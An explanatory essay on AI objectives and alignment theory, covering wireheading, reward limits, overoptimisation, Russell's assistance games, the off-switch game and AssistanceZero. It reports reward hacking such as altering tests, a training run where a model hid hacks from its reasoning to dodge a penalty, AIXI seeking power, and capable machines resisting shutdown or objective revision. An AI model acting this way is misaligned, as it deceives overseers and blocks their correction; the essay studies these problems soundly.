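Researchers call this wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes an example and describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, and compared this to a person taking drugs. They suggested a separate goal system that would observe the environment and reward the agent. This works only if the agent can't interfere with the goal system, and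 a more capable agent is more likely to find a way to interfere.

Another approach is to treat the reward signal as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward an agent observes, and assumes a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, it observes 1 whatever the inner reward is. An agent that cares about the true utility gains nothing from this, because the sensor no longer provides any information about that utility.

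Wireheading is a more serious objection to AIXI as a design than to the formula as a measure. An examiner can keep the reward out of the agent's reach by running the simulated environments on a separate computer, but an agent working in the real world might be able to tamper with the hardware that rewards it.

### What reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 the "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Legg and Hutter's formula depends on a similar assumption because it represents every goal as a reward.

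In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that Markov reward, a common kind of reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience, can't express every goal. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*: for any setting with a finite number of situations and actions, there is some way to divide the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones such that no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

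A small example shows why. A robot serves two tables in turn, and its owner doesn't mind whether it pours red or white wine as long as both tables get the same. Let the rewards for red and white be r₁ and w₁ at the first table and r₂ and w₂ at the second. If both tables count equally, the policies have these values:

- Red at both (acceptable): r₁ + r₂
- White at both (acceptable): w₁ + w₂
- Red, then white (unacceptable): r₁ + w₂
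- White, then red (unacceptable): w₁ + r₂

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to r₁ + r₂ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner picks.

The obvious fix is to let the reward depend on what the robot poured last time. Legg and Hutter's environments already allow this, because their rewards can depend on the entire history. So Abel's theorem is a problem for much of practical reinforcement learning but not, by itself, for the universal measure.

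Some limits remain even with histories. Michael Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewards can express an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions. This result depends on certain assumptions about how preferences between policies relate to preferences between outcomes. Four of the conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The fifth is temporal γ-indifference, which means roughly that postponing two outcomes by a step shrinks the difference between them by a discount factor. One of the four axioms is completeness, so anyone who doubts that rational preferences must be complete has the same reason to doubt that rewards can express every rational goal.

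In their 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton hypothesised that perception, memory, language, social intelligence and other abilities all serve to maximise reward. If so, an agent that learned to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could acquire these abilities without each being designed separately. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals.

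Abel's theorem doesn't refute this, since a single simple reward might produce every ability even if other goals can't be written as rewards. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that one number is not enough, because some agents have to balance conflicting objectives and people may want to change the balance later. Language models raise another difficulty for the hypothesis, because they acquired most of their command of language by predicting text, with reward-based training added afterwards. This shows that trial and error in pursuit of reward isn't the only practical route, though not that reward is insufficient. Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, the resulting agent may not do what its designers meant, since the squirrel's full set of abilities would also help it find a delusion box.

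### Utility in place of reward

Wireheading is one reason to take reward out of the theory. Another, given in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), is that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI has a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations, so the environment doesn't have to supply rewards. It keeps the same weighted set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

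Some utility functions must be excluded because they leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility of a history.

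A subtler problem is that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions partway through. Earlier researchers interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally mean that the agent has no idea what comes next, in which case it might assume the worst. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance each time of ending the predictions. Rewards halve in value at every step. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, an agent that assumes the worst expects 1 per step afterwards, the lowest possible reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so it is the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which interpretation is right, and say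 that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

Replacing reward with utility doesn't automatically prevent wireheading either. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking a goal they recognise by observation would also use the delusion box, because the box can show them the goal. They thought an agent that sought knowledge would not consistently use the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that such an agent may learn more from an unpredictable world than from observations generated by code it supplied. But few people want a machine that cares only about learning.

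A utility function over histories can express much more than that, including a preference for never opening the box, but someone has to write it. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the objectives came with the environments, so nobody had to choose between them. Wyeth and Hutter instead have the agent pursue one objective everywhere, and suggest that, for alignment, it should be one a user can specify.

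## Machines that pursue human objectives

It is hard for a user to specify a utility function. In the standard model, people set the objective and the machine pursues it, so a good result depends on people setting the right objective. Russell thinks this is very unlikely outside laboratories and board games. Someone who tells a household robot to keep the kitchen clean also wants it not to hurt the cat, throw away unopened post or wake the baby, and would give up long before listing every such preference.

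Russell therefore proposes rating a machine by how well its actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives, whereas the usual definition rates it by how well they can be expected to achieve its own. In his view, the usual definition is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their own aims, but it was a mistake to apply it to machines, which have no such entitlement. He calls the usual definition unary because it involves only a machine and its objective, and the new one binary because applying it also requires asking what some person wants.

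The amendment makes more sense as a change in what AI researchers should try to build than as a definition of intelligence. Russell describes machines that meet the new standard as "beneficial". As a definition, the amendment would make a burglar's lock-picking robot intelligent from the burglar's point of view but not from the householder's, even though its behaviour is the same. Read as a change of goal, it is, in Wang's terms, a working definition for the field.

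Value alignment is the task of making a machine's objective agree with what people really want. The problem arises only from the objective-based definition, which rates machines by their success at some objective but leaves open whether it is the right one. The problem-solving definition takes the test for success as given, and the imitation-based definition uses people as the standard.

### Wiener's warning and King Midas

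Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described the danger in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he considered machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere effectively once they have started. Anyone using such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The warning applies only to machines like these, since the owner of a slow machine with a working off switch can notice a badly chosen purpose and correct it.

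Russell calls this the King Midas problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also begins with Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The paper describes his wish as an incomplete representation of what he wanted. The magic did exactly what he had asked. If his touch had worked on only one object a week, he would have become rich and still been able to eat, so his failure to exclude food was fatal only because the wish was so powerful.

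### When better optimisation makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which a better optimiser is not more useful, contrary to what AI researchers usually assume. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine has an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute means reducing another.

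Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent limited attention and screen space. The designer's objective includes only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table applies these rules to an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

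| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| As much as possible | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does some good, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. A weak optimiser that stopped at the second row would please the designer. A stronger one continues because its objective can still rise, and the designer loses everything gained so far. The last step adds 0.14 to the machine's objective and subtracts 1.86 from the true utility.

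Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps optimising any fixed objective that omits something the person cares about, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, whatever method the machine uses. The proof requires two conditions. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If that attribute has no lower limit, the person's loss is also unlimited.

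The conditions also limit the result. The designer may care about the weather, but a recommendation system can't trade good weather for clicks, so leaving the weather out of the objective does no harm. The theorem also applies only if optimisation continues indefinitely, and many real systems stop at something like the second row.

Designers can also go wrong by including too much in an objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a little credit to a means as if it were an end. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose the reward is 100 and the whole cycle takes 1,000 steps, so pursuing the goal averages 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives a twentieth of the reward, or 5, for each step spent at a stepping stone on the way, an agent can collect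 5 per step by staying there and never reaching the goal. Midas also treated a means as an end, since gold is useful mainly for what it buys.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In training, they sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a reward without doing the task properly, such as altering a program's tests so that it passes. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

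Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). As training progressed, the model used 61 per cent less of the vocabulary associated with hacking, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

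If those features are a good measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 of them silent), there were about 126 at the end (46 silent). Counting only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a fall from 89 to 80, although the total rose by about a quarter.

The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the model could avoid the penalty by writing about them less. As on the recommendation site, training improved what the objective measured while what people cared about got worse. The evidence is limited because the run was small, was not part of any production model, and measured only signs of hacking. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

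### Correcting the objective

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the machine leave alone everything its objective doesn't mention. On the recommendation site, this would be safe but useless. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7 each, revenue and engagement already have the highest total the resources allow, so the machine would do nothing. It is also hard to build a machine that avoids affecting many things that nobody has listed.

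A second remedy, which works best combined with the first, is for the person to keep revising the objective. In each round the person names two attributes, the one most worth increasing and the one least worth keeping at its present level, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. From the starting point in the table, the first round could cover revenue and diversity. The machine moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and the true utility rises from 16 to 18. The second round does the same for engagement and well-being and brings the utility to 20, the highest possible, without the person ever having to write down a complete objective.

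People need time to see what a machine has done before they revise its objective, so the machine mustn't change the world faster than they can react, which was Wiener's concern. It also mustn't stop them from making revisions. A capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them, because a new objective would lead to worse results by the standard of the old one.

### Three principles

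Russell's answer is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for designing them:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from their behaviour.

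Russell uses "preferences" to mean preferences among lotteries over complete futures, so they cover everything a person might care about, including a cat or a baby. "Behaviour" here includes commands, requests, choices, permissions and even doing nothing.

The second principle is the unusual one. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but still assumed that a machine would know its objective exactly. Russell finds this surprising because, in a problem such as recommending a medical treatment, nobody knows at the outset what the patient, the family and the insurer each want. The standard model still applies as a special case, for tasks such as chess where people can state the whole objective.

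### Assistance games

An assistance game turns the three principles into mathematics. It has two players, a person (H) and a machine (M), who share a reward that only the person fully understands. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by the following parts, given here in slightly different notation:

- S is the set of possible states of the environment.
- Aᴴ and Aᴹ are the actions available to the person and the machine.
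- Θ is the set of goals the person might have. The person knows the actual goal, θ, and the machine does not.
- p(s₁, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal.
- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴹ) is the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- γ is the discount factor.

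The person's policy, π_H, chooses actions based on the current state and θ. The machine's policy, π_M, has to choose based on the states and actions so far, without θ. Together they earn

J(π_H, π_M) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴹ; θ) ]

where E is the average over everything uncertain, including the goal. For a given π_H, the machine's best response is the π_M that makes J as large as possible.

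Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea and wanting coffee. The owner moves the teapot. Someone who wants tea would do this 90 per cent of the time, and someone who wants coffee would do it 30 per cent of the time, to get at the cups behind it. The probability that the owner wants tea rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. The robot might now put the kettle on, which helps in either case, and wait before opening the tea or the coffee.

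The owner also knows that the robot is watching, and might save time by holding up the tea. This distinguishes assistance games from the older method of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from behaviour that its presence does not affect.

Russell reports that machines solving such games generally try not to disturb things whose value they don't know. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, leaving unmentioned things alone, can follow from that uncertainty without a separate rule.

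### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues used a small assistance game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. In the game, the machine is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

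- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0.
- **Switch off:** 0.
- **Defer to a fully informed person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

So the machine defers. No rule requires it to obey, and it has no interest in its own survival either way. It leaves the switch alone because the person's decision carries information about the only thing it is trying to achieve. With U for the value of the action, the general result is

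E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to a fully informed person, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options, so deferring is never worse than either.

Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−15) = 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6, which is still better than 0. In this example, deferring has some value as long as the person is right more than half the time.

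The incentive shrinks as the machine grows more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer, person fully informed | Defer, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a fully informed person. If the person sometimes errs, the machine stops deferring before it is certain, at a probability of about 86 per cent in this example.

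A machine is sometimes right to override a person. A self-driving car, for example, should not stop on a motorway because a two-year-old passenger has pressed the off switch. If the machine's probabilities are accurate, the person does better on average when it overrides a likely mistake. But the probabilities may be wrong. Russell's result that such machines don't harm people on average depends on assumptions about the machines' initial beliefs. If a machine initially gives zero probability to the preference a person actually has, no amount of protest will change that, because under the rules of probability, evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

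Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, raised a related objection that he called the problem of fully updated deference. He argued that once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to listen to them, even if it still isn't sure what they want. Russell accepts the mathematics behind this. He notes that when uncertainty about the objective can't be resolved, a machine can replace the possible objectives with their average and treat that as fixed. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −15 if it is bad, and the machine thinks it is good with probability 0.7. Suppose the machine also believes that the person's reaction would tell it nothing more. The action is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, so the machine goes ahead whatever the person says.

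A defender of assistance games can reply that this point may never come, since people's preferences keep changing and there is nearly always more to learn. That is plausible, but the off switch then depends on the machine's own estimate of how much it has left to learn. Although the off-switch game describes a good reason for a machine to accept correction, a designer who wants the switch to work even when the machine's beliefs are badly wrong needs another safeguard.

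### Misreading people

The machine's estimate of what people want depends on its model of how they behave. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses after a blunder. A machine that assumed people always choose the best way to get what they want would conclude that the player had wanted to lose. To avoid such errors, the machine needs a model that accounts for how people think, including the kinds of mistakes they make. Newell and Simon's study of human problem solving is useful here, although they didn't intend it for this purpose.

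Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only on a very small scale, typically with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one in the video game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A person and an AI assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person can see the design. The pair gains a point for each block placed or removed correctly and loses a point for each one placed or removed wrongly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, but they have some structure, since houses tend to have walls and roofs. The assistant can dig foundations without knowing much about the design, but it needs to know much more to decorate.

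Standard reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with that reward might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

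Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible sequences of moves. Unlike AlphaZero, which is given the rules and the conditions for winning, the assistant isn't given the design or its partner's next actions. A neural network therefore predicts both, estimating the design as a probability for each type of block at each position, and the program uses these predictions to plan.

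AssistanceZero trains an assistant with a simulated person, and the researchers compared eight such simulations. Two behaved like nearly perfect builders and were poor at predicting what real people did. One of these finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these two performed worst, much as Russell's chess example would suggest. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

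The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language model training. Each assistant worked with the same simulated person, and every pair completed an average of at least 89 per cent of the house.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what a builder will do next | 240 | 2% |
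| The same, then trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people also took part. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the assistant trained to imitate an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. They used significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

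The experiment answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy examples. It gives much less reason to think that a machine could learn human values the same way. The participants worked from a blueprint on the screen, so they had a complete and correct objective for the assistant to discover, which Russell thinks people seldom have. The experiment also had nothing like an off switch.

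Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games can eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They object that a model can get good ratings by fooling the raters, and that it has little reason to ask users what they mean when each answer is rated separately. In their proposal, a language model plays the user and has a written task description that the assistant can't see. A second model judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and no reason to fool the simulated user. But it would be optimising the second model's verdict, so the King Midas problem would return if that verdict differed from what real users want.

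### Whose preferences?

The basic assistance game has one person, but most important decisions affect many people who want different things. Russell lists this among the open problems. One difficulty is comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose Ann wants the office warm and Ben wants it cool. A machine gives the warm office a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and the cool office 0 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. If it adds their utilities, the warm office wins by 1 to 0.6. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the scale of anyone's utilities, so doubling all of Ben's numbers describes the same preferences. The cool office then wins by 1.2 to 1. The machine can't infer which scale to use from Ann's and Ben's choices between temperatures, or between gambles on them.

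Other conflicts would remain even with a common scale. If two neighbours each want to be richer than the other, no machine can satisfy both. Some people want others to suffer, and a machine that serves everyone's preferences equally would have to give that wish some weight. Economists and moral philosophers have long studied these questions without agreeing on a solution, and Russell doesn't claim to have one. Part of the answer has to come from ethics or politics, because someone must decide whose wishes should count and how much.

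One person can also have conflicting preferences at different times. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. He also worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The first principle doesn't clearly forbid this, since a recommendation system that made its users want only its recommendations might then satisfy their new preferences very well.

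### The case against preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that the problem is treating preferences as the target. They say that people often work out their preferences from their values when they have to choose. A ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, and people may hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, partly because they reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that preferences be complete.

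An alternative proposal is to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, agreed on by the people it affects. A student using an AI tutor may want the answer to tonight's homework, but a good tutor helps the student learn to find it. People already judge doctors, accountants and teachers by such standards, and don't expect them to maximise anyone's utility. The proposal also copes better with disagreement among people, because those who disagree about what matters in life can often agree on what a tutor should do.

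Russell could accept much of this. Preferences, in his sense, cover complete futures, so a student who wants to pass the exam next summer has a preference for learning, whatever the student asks for tonight. A written standard for tutors can also leave things out, just as an objective can. If the standard mentions exam results but not curiosity, a powerful tutoring system may harm students' curiosity, as the recommendation system harmed well-being.

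The remaining disagreement is whether people always have a ranking for the machine to discover. In an assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, exist from the beginning and the person knows them. Russell mentions versions in which people are unsure of their own preferences, but θ still exists in those versions. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one may have no settled ranking of the two, and may need to talk to family, wait, or imagine each future before forming one. A machine that treats this hesitation as noisy evidence of a hidden utility function will eventually settle on an answer and act on it, even though the patient has not yet chosen.

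## Is solving problems a special case of achieving objectives?

Russell's amendment changes whose objectives count, but the standard for a machine is still how well it achieves objectives. If solving a problem is one way of achieving an objective, the problem-solving definition is a narrower version of the same idea, not a rival to it.

Russell thinks solving problems is a special case of achieving objectives. When he started writing his textbook, the existing ones covered search, game playing and language as unconnected topics. He presented each method as what a rational agent should do under particular assumptions. For search, the assumptions are that the agent can see everything relevant, that each action has only one possible result, and that there are no other agents. Search algorithms make sense then, he said, but they are "all just a special case of rational decision making".

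### Turning a goal into a utility function

The standard way to make this precise is a model called a Markov decision process. An agent moves between states, and each action leads to possible next states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent collects rewards and pays costs along the way. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, treat classical planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, as a process of this kind with four restrictions:

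- Every action has a single possible result, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1.
- The agent knows which state it starts in.
- Only reaching a goal state earns a reward.
- Nothing more happens once the agent gets there.

If the reward is 1, then

EU(plan) = 1 if the plan reaches the goal, and 0 if it does not.

When the problem can be solved, the plans with the highest expected utility are exactly its solutions. A discount factor adds a preference for shorter ones. The person locked out of the house can get in with a five-step plan: lift the flowerpot, take the key, unlock the door, open it and walk in. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that plan scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a plan that wastes two steps first scores 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

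Boutilier and colleagues describe the classical planner as observing nothing while it acts, whereas Russell assumes it can see everything. For planning, these assumptions are equivalent, because an agent that knows where it starts and what every action will do doesn't need to observe anything.

Search is still needed even though it is a special case, because its restrictive assumptions make fast algorithms possible. The main example in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether mail is waiting, give 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would give 409,600. Standard methods for Markov decision processes consider every state, while planning algorithms use patterns in the goals and actions to avoid considering most of them. If the robot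 has only partial information and its work never ends, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

### The reduction in reverse

The older school had already said something close to Russell's view. In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon wrote that researchers measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" when a task is varied, difficult and complex. They thought this was easy to miss when tasks are narrow, because designers can then foresee every variation. They expected it to become more obvious as people tried to make computers "our agents" in the natural world. They also allowed for uncertainty, describing chess programs as judging a line of play by rough measures of how likely it is to lead to a win. But their account of a problem has no way to weigh one end against another, since a candidate solution either passes the test or fails.

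Chen suggests the reverse, that optimising rewards is just one kind of complex problem. In Newell and Simon's terms, the generator would produce policies, and the test would accept a policy if no other has a higher expected utility.

This works, but the test is awkward. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking at it, but checking that a policy is the best requires knowing something about all the alternatives. In chess, confirming that a move is the best can be as hard as finding it. It is easier to test whether a policy is good enough. Boutilier and colleagues describe planners that accept any plan whose probability of reaching the goal exceeds a chosen threshold, an approach known as satisficing.

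Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 90 per cent of attempts, the robot can't tell whether it has succeeded, and trying again does no harm. Two attempts succeed with probability 0.99 and three with probability 0.999. Under the goal "have the cup, with the highest possible probability", the robot should go on grasping forever. A threshold of 95 per cent lets it stop after two. So does expected utility, if the cup is worth 100 points and each attempt costs 2:

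- One attempt: 90 − 2 = 88
- Two attempts: 99 − 4 = 95
- Three attempts: 99.9 − 6 = 93.9

The 95 per cent threshold and the costs give the same answer here. But someone had to choose that threshold, and the natural way to justify it is to compare the value of the cup with the cost of another attempt.

Each definition can treat the other as a special case, so calling one a special case doesn't show which is more basic. Turning a goal into a utility function only requires assigning 1 to outcomes that achieve the goal and 0 to the rest. But turning a decision into a problem requires putting all the probabilities and utilities into the problem statement, so the test for a solution still includes the objective.

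### Driving to the airport

A traveller's flight closes in 60 minutes. The motorway takes 35 minutes on 80 per cent of days and 90 minutes on the rest. The back road always takes 50.

A search program that uses typical times picks the motorway, because 35 is less than 50. Average times don't help, since the motorway's average is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 90 = 46 minutes, which is still less than 50. The program has ignored the fact that on one day in five the motorway makes the traveller miss the flight. Now give catching the flight 100 points and subtract 1 point for each minute of driving:

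- Motorway: 0.8 × (100 − 35) + 0.2 × (0 − 90) = 52 − 18 = 34
- Back road: 100 − 50 = 50

The back road scores best. The older rule, that a plan must be certain to achieve the goal, also selects it, so a problem solver with the right test does just as well here. But if a fallen tree makes the back road take 90 minutes on 1 per cent of days, no route passes the test and the planner returns no plan, even though the back road still scores 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × (−90) = 48.6.

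The best route also depends on how much the flight matters. If catching it is worth F points, the motorway scores 0.8F − 46 and the back road, without the tree, scores F − 50, so the back road is better only when F is above 20. A traveller who could easily take the next flight might set F at 15 and choose the motorway, while a traveller with F above 20 would choose the back road. Both have the goal of catching the flight, so the goal alone doesn't determine which route is best.

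There is also a third route, which takes 30 minutes if the traveller drives at speed past a school.

| Route | Typical time | Average time | Chance of catching the flight | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 35 min | 46 min | 80% | 34 |
| Back road | 50 min | 50 min | 100% | 50 |
| Past the school | 30 min | 30 min | 100% | 70 |

The school route is the fastest, is certain to arrive in time, and has the highest expected utility. Moving from goals to utilities does not rule it out, because the objective left out pedestrians. This is a small case of the value alignment problem. A designer could subtract L points for hitting a child. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the route's expected utility is 70 − L/1,000, which falls below the back road's 50 only when L is more than 20,000. Alternatively, the designer could keep a pass-or-fail test and add a rule against speeding.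 Both repairs work, but they require somebody to think of pedestrians first.

Perhaps a machine could think of them. Simon, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization", and saw no reason to think AI would need unknown concepts to handle ill structured ones. A machine with a large store of knowledge could plausibly find out that the route passes a school and that speeding cars kill children. It is much less likely that it could work out L, because no fact about roads determines how many minutes of driving a given risk to a child is worth. Whoever states the task has to decide that, whichever definition of intelligence they prefer.

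### Handing over a solution or acting on it

A navigation app gives its route to a driver, who can refuse to speed past a school. A self-driving car with the same objective follows the route without that check. The two systems are mathematically the same, since both select the same sequence of actions, but the driver can reject a route for reasons that nobody wrote into the objective. Reducing problem solving to achieving objectives leaves out this check. That is probably its most important omission, because a badly stated problem does little harm while a person still checks the answers.

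Acting also lets an agent use what it learns on the way. Suppose the traveller can spend a minute checking the traffic. The answer then becomes a policy of taking the motorway on good days and the back road on bad days, instead of a single route. This policy scores 100 − 36 = 64 on good days and 100 − 51 = 49 on bad days. Its average is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 49 = 61, which is 11 points better than always taking the back road.

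Some work has no final goal, even one like "arrive by noon". The office robot might tidy the laboratory, deliver all the mail and meet every request for coffee, but a minute later someone will want more coffee. If requests are frequent and delays are heavily penalised, the robot should wait in the coffee room. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a strict goal can't capture this behaviour, because a plan that ends at the goal doesn't cover what happens next. A defender of the problem-solving definition can reply that the problem is to find the best policy for the whole year. This is fair, but a solution that specifies how to act in every situation is hard to tell apart from a rational agent.

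How well an agent acts depends on its body as well as its mind. Chen imagines an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person can solve many practical problems better than before, but nobody would say they had become more intelligent. Chen uses this example against the problem-solving definition, but it applies at least as strongly to a definition based on successful action. The usual remedy is to treat the body as part of the environment and compare agents that control the same body.

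### Ability and motivation

In the examples so far, the agent has been trying to solve the problem. Suppose a child takes a reasoning test with 40 questions, each with eight possible answers. The child could get 36 right by working for 40 minutes, but doesn't care about the test and wants to go out to play. So the child guesses, finishes in two minutes and gets about five right.

Next week the examiner offers a treat for each correct answer. If a treat is worth two minutes of play to the child, working is worth 72 − 40 = 32 minutes and guessing is worth 10 − 2 = 8 minutes. The child works and gets 36 answers right.

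The child did badly the first time by the examiner's objective, but guessing was an excellent decision by the child's own objective, since it gained 38 minutes of play. People mean something else by the child's reasoning ability, which was the same in both weeks. Russell words the objective-based definition in terms of how well a machine's actions can be expected to achieve "its objectives", and on that wording the child behaved intelligently both times. The problem-solving definition does better here because it concerns what someone is able to solve.

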